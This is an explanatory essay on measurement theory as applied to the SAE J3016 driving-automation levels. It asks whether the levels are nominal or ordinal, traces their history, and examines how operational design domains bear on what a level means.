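# Are Autonomy Levels Ordinal or Nominal? Measurement Scales for Driving Automation and AI Agents

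## What are the SAE levels, and what do nominal and ordinal mean?

The SAE levels of driving automation are six categories, numbered 0 to 5, that describe how a person and a machine share the work of driving. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, and at Level 5 a machine can drive wherever a reasonably skilled person could. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued the levels in January 2014 as document J3016. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard defines terms but sets no requirements for cars, and its use is voluntary.

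J3016 is nonetheless today's prevalent taxonomy, according to Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*. They found that the media pass the levels on to the public, buyers consider them when choosing a car, and manufacturers and policymakers rely on them to communicate inside and outside their organisations.

SAE International numbers its levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. In the 2021 edition, it calls them nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers distinguish categories but do not rank them, even though they look like a ranking. The claim also matters outside the car industry because people have begun to number the autonomy of AI agents in a similar way. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with varying human involvement.

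### The vocabulary of driving automation

An SAE level describes one driving-automation feature, such as a traffic-jam pilot or automated valet parking, so a car usually has no level of its own. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle with Level 1 adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead), Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. The level at any moment is that of the feature the driver has switched on, or Level 0 if every feature is off. The feature's level and the vehicle's level are effectively the same only for vehicles that run without a driver on every trip.

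The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of driving. It has six parts:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- watching the surroundings, which includes recognising objects and events and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures

The two parts of the task that involve watching and responding are together called object and event detection and response (OEDR). Decisions about where to go, when, and by which route are "strategic" and fall outside the task, so navigation software that picks the route does not raise a feature's level.

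A system also has to do its share of the driving on a sustained basis, both during events on the road and between them. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it does not count as driving automation. Neither does conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of traffic. A car with only these two aids is at Level 0, no matter how much they help the driver.

Fallback is the response required when a system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was built for. A person may resume driving, or the person or the system may bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may park on the shoulder or only stop in its lane. A system that can drive may still depend on a person for fallback. For example, a traffic-jam feature can handle the whole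 driving task for an hour, then reach a crash scene it cannot get past and need a person to steer around the wreck.

A feature's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, including the roads, speeds, weather, places and times. These conditions can't be told from the level alone. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle for use on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

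### The six levels

A feature's level depends on the answers to five questions. Does the system control either steering or speed? Does it control both at once? Does it also perform the OEDR? Does it also perform the fallback? Is its domain limited?

| Level | Who steers | Who controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who handles fallback | Is the domain limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
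| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System or driver | Driver if the system steers, otherwise system | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Yes |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | System | Yes |
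| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | System | No |

At Levels 1 and 2, the entry "driver" under watching the road is only partly accurate, because the system also detects and responds to some objects. Adaptive cruise control could not work otherwise. But these systems cannot recognise some events, so the driver has to supervise throughout and complete the OEDR. The driver can sometimes do this from outside the car. In one Level 2 parking feature, the owner stands on the pavement and holds down a button on the key fob while the car moves into a space. The owner is the driver because they watch for hazards and release the button to stop the car if, for example, a dog runs into its path.

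At Level 3 the system performs the entire driving task, and the person becomes what the standard calls a fallback-ready user. This person may stop watching the road but must stay receptive to a request to intervene, which is the system's alert that someone must take over. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people notice without monitoring it. After the alert the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person must also react to obvious mechanical trouble, such as a burst tyre, even without an alert. Some features that can park the car on a clear shoulder when there is one are still Level 3, because Level 4 requires that the system can reach a minimal risk condition whenever necessary.

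When a freeway is about to end, a Level 4 feature designed for freeways may alert the person in the driver's seat that it is time to drive. If that person is asleep, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition without help. The person can sleep because they are only a passenger while the feature is driving, whereas the design of a Level 3 feature gives its user a role that requires staying awake.

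Level 5 removes the limits on the domain, within reason. A Level 5 system must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. It may be unable to drive in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road, as a person would be. A system that could drive on every road in the United States but stopped at the Canadian border for legal reasons would still qualify.

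In *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, Fernández Llorca (2021) describes the system as assisting the driver at Levels 1 and 2, the driver as assisting the system at Level 3, and the human as a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. The six levels thus contain only three roles for a person in the car, and the steps between neighbouring levels differ in kind. The step from 1 to 2 takes another part of the work away from someone who is still driving. At the step from 2 to 3, that person stops driving. The step from 4 to 5 changes only the places and conditions in which the person is a passenger.

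### German names and American numbers

The categories existed before they were numbered. Around 2010, a project group at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) wanted to find out how German traffic and liability law would treat automated cars, and it needed categories that lawyers could use. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, set out five degrees in a table dated 6 September 2010: driver only, assisted, partial automation, high automation and full automation. The degrees had names but no numerals, and they differed in the work they left to the driver.

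Three invented motorway products show the method. All control steering and speed on the same kind of road, up to some top speed. With the "motorway assistant", the driver must watch constantly. The "motorway chauffeur" frees the driver from watching but may request a takeover, with some lead time. The "motorway pilot" also requests a takeover, and brakes to a standstill if nobody responds. Today these products would be classified as Levels 2, 3 and 4, respectively.

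Numbered levels came from the United States. Roads & Bridges' *AUTOMATED VEHICLES* (2013) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published advice at the end of May 2013 for states that wanted to allow testing of self-driving cars. NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* describes automation as a continuum and divides it into five levels, 0 to 4, which apply to whole vehicles.

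SAE International followed with its own levels in January 2014. It largely adopted the BASt categories, numbered them, shifted some of the names and added a sixth level for systems without a limited domain. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| SAE International, 2014 | BASt, 2010 | NHTSA, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver only | 0: No automation |
| 1: Driver assistance | Assisted | 1: Function-specific automation |
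| 2: Partial automation | Partial automation | 2: Combined function automation |
| 3: Conditional automation | High automation | 3: Limited self-driving automation |
| 4: High automation | Full automation | 4: Full self-driving automation |
| 5: Full automation | No counterpart | 4: Full self-driving automation |

The match is loose in places. NHTSA counted electronic stability control and ordinary cruise control as Level 1, while both are Level 0 under the current standard. "High automation" required a human on standby in the German scheme but does not in the SAE scheme. The motorway pilot doesn't fit NHTSA's Level 3, because it does not depend on a standby driver, or its Level 4, which required the car to drive an entire trip. The meanings of "4" and "high" therefore depend on the scheme.

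SAE International's *Automated Driving*, the leaflet for the 2014 edition, has text that supports each side of the later dispute about ranking. It describes "categorical distinctions for a step-wise progression through the levels", but it also says that the levels imply no particular order of market introduction. The last column of its summary table lists "driving modes", such as expressway merging or low-speed traffic jams, where later editions have the operational design domain (ODD).

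NHTSA's *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (2016) still placed fully autonomous vehicles at Level 4 of the agency's own scale. By December 2018, NHTSA's web page *Automated Vehicles for Safety* showed the SAE levels instead and presented them as successive stages. It listed them under the heading "The Road to Full Automation" and predicted that self-driving vehicles would reach American roads by "progressing through six levels".

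### Stevens's four types of scale

The terms "nominal" and "ordinal" come from a dispute over whether sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years and ended in disagreement, chiefly over what measurement is. The evidence it considered included a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. In response, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) deliberately defined measurement broadly, as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different types of scale, and Stevens distinguished four.

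The scales differ in how far one can change the numerals without losing anything the scale was meant to record. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates the idea with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion about length should not depend on which unit someone used. Stevens's rule is to use only statistics that stay the same under every permitted change of numerals.

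| Scale | What the numerals record | Permitted relabelling | Statistics that become usable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one exchange of labels | Number of cases, mode, contingency correlation | Football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | Also greater or less | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Mean, standard deviation, product-moment correlation | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
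| Ratio | Also equal ratios | x′ = ax, with a positive | Coefficient of variation | Length, weight |

Each type of scale in the table also allows the statistics of the types above it. With football numbers, one can count players, and with numbered classes, one can also find the most common class (the mode), but an average shirt number would be meaningless. Minerals can be ordered by hardness, so one can also find the specimen in the middle (the median). Any relabeling that keeps the order leaves the same specimen in the middle.

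Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so ratios depend on the scale. A day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as one at 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. If every value x becomes ax + b, the mean changes in the same way, so the city with the higher average temperature in Celsius also has the higher average in Fahrenheit. Length has a true zero, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

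Stevens's own work is not fully consistent about which statistics belong to which scale. In 1946 he listed rank-order correlation under interval scales because, he said, it assumes equal gaps between successive ranks. His 1959 table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists it under ordinal scales.

### Averaging two fleets

Suppose the SAE levels are at least ordinal, so that a higher number means more automation. Fleet X has one feature at Level 1 and one at Level 4, and Fleet Y has two at Level 2. The mean level is 2.5 for X and 2 for Y, so a report might conclude that Fleet X is more automated.

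If we replace the labels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 0, 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, the order stays the same, so the new labels are equally valid on an ordinal scale. Fleet X now has a 1 and a 7, with a mean of 4, and Fleet Y has two 5s, with a mean of 5. Fleet Y now has the higher mean instead of Fleet X, although the cars haven't changed.

A little algebra shows where the result comes from. Write f(n) for the new label of Level n. Fleet X has the higher mean when f(1) + f(4) is greater than 2f(2), which is the same as saying that

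f(4) − f(2) > f(2) − f(1).

The comparison of means therefore depends on whether the distance from Level 2 to Level 4 is greater than the distance from Level 1 to Level 2. These distances are 2 and 1 with the usual numerals, but 2 and 4 with the new ones. An ordinal scale contains no information about such distances, so the person who compared the means assumed them without noticing.

People can reasonably disagree about which step between levels is the biggest, and therefore about which distances to use. For NHTSA, the major distinction between its Levels 1 and 2 was that at Level 2 the driver could have hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals at the same time. Someone who finds that important might widen the gap between 1 and 2, as the new labels do, and then fleet Y wins. In 2014, SAE International pointed to the line between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over the whole driving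 task. If that gap is widened instead, with the labels 0, 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, fleet X wins by 4 to 2.

Some comparisons of means hold under every relabelling that keeps the order. If one fleet has features at Levels 2 and 4 and another at Levels 1 and 3, the first always has the higher mean, because it is ahead pair by pair. But comparing the pairs already shows which fleet is ahead, so the mean adds nothing. Comparisons of medians also hold, provided that each fleet has an actual middle case. If fleet X gains another Level 4 feature and fleet Y another Level 2 feature, the medians are 4 and 2 with the old labels and 7 and 5 with the labels that put Y ahead before, so X has the higher median under both. The means are 3 and 2 with the old labels, but both are 5 with the new ones.

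Statisticians have never all accepted Stevens's typology as a set of rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results by averaging ordinal data, and he saw little good in outlawing the practice. He wrote that the error is larger the more unequal the steps are. This helps justify averaging where the steps are probably close to equal, but it does little to justify averaging SAE levels, where one step removes a task, another ends the person's role as driver, and another only widens the operating domain. An average SAE level is meaningless without a reason to treat those steps as equal.

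If the levels are nominal, even the medians are meaningless. Any two labels on a nominal scale can be swapped, so "Level 2" and "Level 4" could trade places throughout the standard with no loss of information. Fleet Y would then consist of two Level 4 features, and fleet X of one at Level 1 and one at Level 2. We could say only that Y's features are of the same kind and X's are not.

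## Are the levels nominal, as the standard says, or ordinal?

In a heading in section 8.3 of the 2021 edition of its standard, SAE International calls level assignments "nominal, rather than ordinal" and never fractional. If they were nominal, the order of the numerals would carry no information, and the labels "Level 2" and "Level 4" could be swapped without loss. SAE explains the heading more narrowly, saying that the levels are not a hierarchy of merit, technological sophistication or deployment order, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2.

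These denials do not show that the levels are nominal. House numbers do not rank houses by comfort or price, but they do show the order of the houses along the street. Similarly, the levels could rank features by something other than merit, sophistication or date, and Section 8.3 contains no argument against this possibility.

### How "nominal" entered the standard

The standard did not call the levels "nominal" at first. The word does not appear in SAE International's 2014 leaflet, which describes a "step-wise progression", or in the second edition of the standard, issued in September 2016. The second edition has headings such as "Level or Category 3", which sound less like a ranking, and it describes the levels as discrete and mutually exclusive. But it also repeats the phrase about a step-wise progression, in a list of the changes that SAE International made to the German categories.

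SAE International added the nominal clause, Section 8.3, in the standard's third edition in June 2018. At the front of that edition, SAE explained that it had added clarifications, especially in Section 8, because people frequently misunderstood some of the concepts. The 2021 edition kept Section 8.3 with only trivial wording changes.

SAE International did not change how it sorts features into levels when it added the clause calling them nominal. The 2016 and 2021 editions use the same five criteria, and the 2016 edition kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of 2014. So if the levels are nominal now, they already were when SAE first presented them as a progression. The clause is a claim about how to read the definitions, so readers can check it against them.

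In the 2021 edition, SAE International still uses the numerals as if their order mattered. It calls Levels 1 and 2 the "lower two levels" and Levels 3 to 5 the "upper three". It explains that a Level 5 feature would not automatically be "demoted" to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle. The names of the levels run from "no" and "partial" to "high" and "full". The last page still includes the step-wise progression.

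Suppose an editor exchanged "Level 2" and "Level 4" throughout the text. Every definition would still pick out the same features, so the standard would still define its terms. But the systems that perform the whole driving task, which are now Levels 3 to 5, would become Levels 2, 3 and 5. At present, someone who knows that nobody has to supervise a Level 3 feature can infer the same for every higher number, whereas the numbers on football shirts support no such inference. After the exchange, the inference would fail at Level 4.

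SAE International and ISO began work on a new edition in August 2023 and plan to issue it as a technical specification. The public project record gives a title and a start date but no wording, so it is unclear whether the new edition will keep the clause that calls the levels nominal. The clause stands for now, since the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed the 2021 text as current and under review in September 2026.

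### One level per feature

Under Section 8.4 of the standard's 2021 edition, the levels are mutually exclusive and each feature has exactly one. SAE International explains that a traffic-jam feature cannot be both Level 3 and Level 4 because it either always manages the fallback by itself or sometimes relies on a person.

This can make the level depend on a small difference in what a person does. In an interview SAE International published in 2021, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, described a driverless city vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the opposing lane. The vehicle is Level 3 if someone in the operations centre steers it around the car with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre on its own.

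We can't tell from mutual exclusivity whether the levels are nominal or ordinal, because both kinds of categories can be mutually exclusive. Blood groups and age groups are both mutually exclusive, for example, but only age groups have an order.

### Five yes-or-no questions

Research on attitudes offers a better test. In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman studied when a set of yes-or-no answers measures a single thing. For example, a questionnaire might ask people whether they are taller than 150, 160 and 170 centimetres. Three questions have eight possible patterns of answers, but only four can occur if everyone answers correctly, because anyone taller than one of these heights is also taller than the lower ones. The number of yes answers therefore determines the pattern. Someone with two must have said yes to 150 and 160 and no to 170. Questions that nest like this form a Guttman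 scale, and the number of yes answers puts people in order.

The following coding is this report's own and applies Guttman's idea to the standard's definitions. SAE International does not present its levels this way. The coding records whether a feature controls steering, controls speed, performs the full OEDR, performs the fallback, and works without a domain limit.

| Level | Steering | Speed | Full OEDR | Fallback | No domain limit | Yes answers |
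|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| 1, lane centring | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |
| 1, adaptive cruise control | No | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |

Five yes-or-no questions allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of answers, but only seven occur, one for each level plus a second for Level 1. Level 0 has no yes answers, and each higher level has all those of the level below plus one more. The level number therefore equals the number of yes answers, so it is not an arbitrary label, even if the people who chose it did not intend it as a count.

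The standard's criteria are cumulative. SAE International asks whether the system "also" performs the OEDR, and then whether it "also" performs the fallback. It describes the elements of each level as minimum rather than maximum capabilities, so a feature can do more than its level requires.

The count does not turn the levels into an interval or ratio scale, because it depends on how we divide up the work. The dynamic driving task has six parts, and the coding above covers four of them with the questions on steering, speed and OEDR. If we count all six parts separately, then add fallback and the absence of a domain limit, Levels 0 to 5 score 0, 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, since a Level 3 system takes over the four remaining parts at once. Fleet X won by 4 to 2 in the earlier example with these labels. Both ways of counting give the same order of levels but different distances between them.

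Nesting also explains the ban on fractions better than the word "nominal" does. Some ordinal scales allow fractions. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, a fingernail rates about 2.5 because it can scratch gypsum (2) but not calcite (3). Neighbouring SAE levels differ by a single yes-or-no answer, so no pattern of answers can lie between them.

A feature may still come close to the next level. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 feature that can reach a minimal risk condition by itself in most foreseeable conditions, but not all. Calling it a "partial" Level 4 would violate the definitions, because the user still has to be ready to take over. As Wendling said in the interview with SAE International, "There are no in-betweens!" The feature is therefore classified as not performing the fallback, just like a Level 3 feature that can never reach a minimal risk condition without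 its user.

### Where the order weakens

A perfect Guttman scale with five questions has six patterns, but the table has seven because Level 1 has two. Lane centring steers and adaptive cruise control manages speed, so neither does everything the other does, and the definitions don't rank either as more automated. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked, as this one does, is called a partial order.

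SAE International's criteria don't separate Level 1 features that control steering from those that control speed. The first criterion is whether the system controls steering or speed, and the next is whether it controls both. If "or" means "at least one", the six levels produce exactly six patterns and a perfect Guttman scale. This choice has little effect on the ranking, since both kinds of Level 1 feature rank above Level 0 and below Level 2. It is right to give them the same number, as long as nobody takes it to mean that they do the same thing.

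The 25 missing patterns are a more serious matter. Engineers could build many of the combinations that the table lacks, whereas nobody can be taller than 170 centimetres without being taller than 160. In the 2018 edition, SAE International calls driving and fallback distinct functions and notes that a system that can perform one cannot necessarily perform the other. In the 2016 edition, it describes a parking feature that comes close to one of the missing patterns. The feature controls steering and speed while the user stands outside the car, but it depends on a person to watch for hazards. If the system fails, the feature stops the car in its path by itself. The standard has no row for this combination, and the feature counts as Level 2.

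Some missing patterns would break the ranking if the standard allowed them. For example, a feature might be able to drive on every road that a person could manage, but need someone on standby in case it fails. Its only "no" would be for fallback. A Level 4 valet-parking feature also has a single "no", for its limited domain. Neither feature would do everything the other does, so we could not say which ranks higher. This problem does not arise in the standard, because every Level 3 feature has a limited domain.

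The levels are thus neatly ordered partly because of which rows SAE International chose to include. In attitude research, by contrast, a Guttman scale is a finding that respondents can refute by giving the "wrong" combination of answers. A new car can't refute the nesting of the SAE levels in that way and can only fit the rows badly.

The system takes over no further task between Levels 4 and 5, so Level 5 ranks higher only because it has no domain limit. Yet the definitions do not guarantee that a Level 5 system can handle every situation that some Level 4 feature can. SAE International mentions a Level 4 feature for high-speed convoys, in which the gaps between vehicles are so small that human drivers may be unable to keep them safely. A Level 5 system has to handle only the conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage, so it might be unable to join such a convoy.

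Level 0 raises a different difficulty, because the 2021 edition of the standard describes its domain in two ways. The summary table has "n/a" for Level 0, which makes sense if there is no system whose domain could have limits. The coding above treats this entry as a no. But section 6 describes Level 5 as having no domain limits "like Level 0", a comparison that the 2016 and 2018 editions do not make. If we follow section 6 and change the last answer for Level 0 to yes, Level 0 has a yes that Levels 1 to 4 lack. It then ranks below Level 5 and is not comparable with any of the others.

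The "n/a" is more appropriate here than the comparison in section 6, because the five criteria concern what a system does, and at Level 0 there is no system. The comparison is better suited to describing where each way of driving is available. A person driving at Level 0 can use any ordinary road in any manageable weather, and so can a system at Level 5. Features at Levels 1 to 4 work only under specific conditions, so a ranking by availability would put Levels 0 and 5 in a tie for first.

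### The order of the human roles

Ordering the levels by the user's role gives a coarser ranking than ordering them by the system's role. The three user roles are driver, fallback-ready user and passenger, from most responsibility for driving to least. They don't distinguish Level 0 from Level 2, or Level 4 from Level 5.

Individual duties do not follow even this coarse order. At Levels 1 and 2 the driver hands over some of the driving task but also has to supervise the system and decide when it is appropriate to use it, duties that do not exist at Level 0. Whether this leaves the driver with less work cannot be determined from the definitions and would have to be studied in people.

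A person's role at a given level also depends on where they are. Before 2021, SAE International's category for vehicles designed to run without a driver on every trip included only Levels 4 and 5. The 2021 edition of the standard also allows Level 3 vehicles if a fallback-ready user can take over remotely, which makes the people on board passengers. An ordinary car with a Level 4 freeway feature needs someone to drive it to and from the freeway, so a person who cannot drive could travel alone in the Level 3 vehicle but not in the Level 4 one.

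On the human side, the levels can also be ordered by whether the system may delay when the user asks it to disengage, though this order has only two steps. At Levels 1 to 3 the system has to disengage immediately, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 highway feature in a tight curve, which may hand over gradually as the user's steering shows that they are fully back in charge. The convoy feature may wait until it has taken the car out of the convoy.

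### What the numbers can rank

The same six numerals are thus ordinal for some purposes and not for others. This fits Velleman and Wilkinson's 1993 argument that scale type depends on the question someone is using the data to answer and is not a fixed property of the data.

Their example is a raffle at a reception, where guests received numbered tickets in the order they arrived. The winning number was 126. One guest checked whether it matched her ticket, which only required treating the numbers as distinct names. She also looked around and doubted that there were 126 people in the room, which required treating the number as a count. Another guest, who had a lower number, used the order of the numbers to work out that he had arrived too early to win.

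This argument applies only when the numbers were assigned in some order. The tickets showed who came first only because someone handed them out in sequence. If the guests had drawn them from a hat, the second guest could have learned nothing about his timing from his ticket. The SAE criteria put the levels in order, because a feature gets a higher number only if it meets the conditions of the level below and one more. We can therefore use the numbers to compare how much of the driving manufacturers designed their features to do, but not to compare the features on anything outside the criteria.

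Stevens's definition of measurement leads to the same conclusion, although Velleman and Wilkinson were criticising how others used his typology. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals according to rules, and the rule for assigning SAE levels includes an order.

| Question | Order that the level numbers give |
|---|---|
| Which driving functions does the system perform by design? | 0, 1, 2, 3, then 4 and 5 together; the two kinds of Level 1 feature are not comparable |
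| Can the system drive wherever a person could? | Level 5 above all others |
| How much responsibility for driving does the user have? | Three steps: 0 to 2, then 3, then 4 and 5 |
| May the system delay handing back control? | Two steps: 1 to 3, then 4 and 5 |
| Where can people use this way of driving? | None: Levels 0 and 5 have no limits, and Levels 1 to 4 do |
| How much work does the user have? | None by definition |
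| How sophisticated is the technology? | None |
| Which came into use first? | None |
| Which is better? | None that holds for everyone |

No single row ranks all the levels from 0 to 5. The full order comes from combining the first two rows: the system's functions rank Levels 0 to 4, and Level 5 ranks highest because it has no domain limit. Combining them is reasonable, since both rows concern the system's capabilities and never rank two levels in opposite orders within the standard. But it is a choice, and someone who cares only about the division of work has no reason to rank Level 5 above Level 4.

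For questions about the division of work, the medians in the earlier fleet example are meaningful again. If the median feature in a fleet is at Level 2, at least half of the features leave the driver to watch the road. The mean level still has no such interpretation, because the criteria order the levels without defining the distances between them.

SAE International's three denials are well supported. Level 4 people movers and airport shuttles have run on enclosed courses for decades, as SAE International points out, so Level 4 came into use long before carmakers offered Level 3 traffic-jam features. A higher level can also need simpler technology, because a shuttle behind barriers has to cope with far less than a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather.

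Sophistication also varies within a level. In SAE International's 2021 interview, the interviewers described General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise as widely considered the most sophisticated system then available. Wendling replied that it was Level 2 because it could not guarantee a warning whenever something went wrong. A far simpler combination of lane centring and adaptive cruise control would also be Level 2.

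Merit depends on the person and the trip. A commuter with a long freeway drive may get more from a Level 2 feature that works for the whole trip than from a Level 4 feature that only parks the car. Someone who cannot drive has no use for the Level 2 feature. SAE International comes close to ranking the levels by merit for that person when it remarks that only a Level 5 vehicle could meet all the travel needs that other people meet by driving themselves. This does not contradict section 8.3, which denies that the numbers *imply* an order of merit, but it shows that some users can have good reasons to prefer a higher level.

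### The case for calling the levels nominal

The word "nominal" is still a reasonable choice given SAE International's intended readers, who were not measurement theorists. Many of them saw the levels as stages that cars would pass through on the way to full automation, and NHTSA's web page still presented the levels that way six months after the clause appeared. A blunt word may do more to discourage this reading than a careful account of which attributes have an order.

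Wrongly treating levels as nominal is also safer than wrongly treating them as ordinal, which may well lead to false conclusions. Counting the features at each level, or finding the most common level, is valid on either scale, so someone who ignores a real order misses some valid conclusions but does not draw false ones. A committee that expects people to misuse an order therefore has a reason to tell them to ignore it.

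Many uses of the levels don't require an order. An engineer or a lawyer may only need to know a feature's category, because that determines what its user has to do. The rules for a Level 3 handover need not be a stricter or looser version of the rules for Level 2, where the driver is driving the whole time. In her interview with SAE International, Wendling called J3016 a convention that could have been different, and said the aim was to draw "a very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5. That line is useful even to someone who ranks neither group above the other.

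The best argument for SAE International's position is that people buy, test and regulate features, and accurately describing a feature takes both its level and its operational design domain. Each yes in the coding holds only within the feature's own domain. A Level 4 parking feature and a Level 3 freeway feature both get a yes for full OEDR, but the parking feature has to detect pedestrians at walking pace, while the freeway feature has to detect traffic at high speed. Level 4 ranks above Level 3, but that doesn't mean the parking feature can do more than the freeway feature. If "nominal" is meant to warn against ranking features by level alone, the warning is sound.

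But "nominal" is the wrong description of the scale. These arguments are reasons to avoid using the order of the levels, or to use it with care, but the definitions still put the levels in order. SAE International itself relies on that order whenever it writes of "lower" levels. Calling the levels nominal may even weaken the warning, since a reader who can see that Level 3 includes everything in Level 2 has a reason to distrust the rest of the clause. A more accurate version would keep the three denials but replace "nominal" with a statement that the levels rank how much of the driving a manufacturer has designed a feature to perform within its domain, with Level 5 set apart because its domain has no limit.

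## How does the operational design domain change what a level means?

Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 whether it works only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at all speeds. SAE International uses this example in section 6 of the 2021 edition to explain that a system's role in driving is "orthogonal" to the conditions in which it performs that role, meaning that either can change without the other. A complete description would need one axis for the role and another for the operational design domain (ODD). But for simplicity, SAE International writes, the taxonomy "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels".

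This collapse keeps most of the information about the role and almost none about the domain. At Levels 1 to 4, the summary table lists every domain as "limited", whether it is a single garage or every road in Europe in dry weather. The domain changes the level number only when removing the limit turns Level 4 into Level 5.

The standard's term for a level combined with an ODD is a usage specification, such as "Level 2 on access-controlled freeways" or "Level 4 at low speeds in designated urban centres". A feature has only one ODD, however many conditions that ODD includes, and it works as designed only when all of them hold. For example, a feature for dry motorways in daylight is outside its ODD on a dry motorway at night.

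### Trading domain for level

A feature needs less capability to reach a given level when its domain is easier. This is why enclosed people movers and airport shuttles could reach Level 4 decades ago, while SAE International sees "a significantly higher technological bar" for a Level 3 feature on open roads.

Chen, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy for Autonomous Vehicles Considering Ambient Road Infrastructure*, give the more extreme example of a hypothetical tunnel that guides vehicles and keeps out pedestrians, cyclists and animals. A vehicle that can stay in its lane but cannot navigate or detect objects in real time would be Level 4 in this tunnel, because nobody ever has to take over, but not on a city street. Their classification is debatable, since Level 4 requires full object and event detection and response (OEDR). But if nothing else can enter the tunnel, there is little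 to detect, and the standard sets no minimum for how much a vehicle must detect.

A manufacturer could raise a feature's level by restricting where it works. Some Level 3 features can park on a clear shoulder by themselves, but need a person where there isn't one. If the manufacturer limits such a feature to roads where a clear shoulder is always available, it can always reach a minimal risk condition without help, so it is now Level 4. The sensors are the same, and the software needs only a new check on where the feature may run. The user may now sleep while the feature drives, but can use it on fewer roads. So although a description states role and domain separately, an engineer can trade one for the other.

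Some combinations of level and domain may not be useful. Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, conclude that Level 4 makes no sense for a feature that can drive on a highway but not use its exits or service areas, because it could not take a sleeping passenger to a safe parking place. Their requirement is stricter than the standard, which accepts a stop in the current lane as a minimal risk condition in some circumstances.

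The level also affects how much a domain's limits constrain the user. Features at Levels 3 and 4 have to monitor their limits and prevent use outside them. The standard does not set this expectation for Levels 1 and 2, where the driver decides when it is appropriate to use the feature. A driver may therefore be able to switch on adaptive cruise control on a wet country road even if its manufacturer designed it for freeways in fair weather. The limit may appear only in the owner's manual.

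### How engineers write down a domain

SAE International describes roles in more detail than the conditions that can make up an ODD, because the range of possible domains is so wide. Other standards, including PAS 1883 (British Standards Institution, 2020) and ISO 34503 (2023), describe those conditions more fully. ISO 34503 groups them into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and fog; and dynamic elements, such as other road users.

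*ISO 34503* also distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains. The ODD covers the conditions a vehicle can handle, while the target domain covers those in which someone wants to operate it. A taxi company that wants to serve a hilly district with frequent fog needs vehicles whose ODD includes hills and fog.

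*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO 34503 attributes into templates that software can check. Its sample domain is in Sweden and has right-hand traffic and ordinary traffic lanes 2.8 metres wide. The lane markings must be clear, not blurred, temporary or missing. Bus, tram and cycle lanes are excluded. The template rejects lane widths outside a set range, and it has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so an engineer must specify it.

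The mathematics is simple. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) treats each condition as an attribute with a set of possible values. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations of these values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

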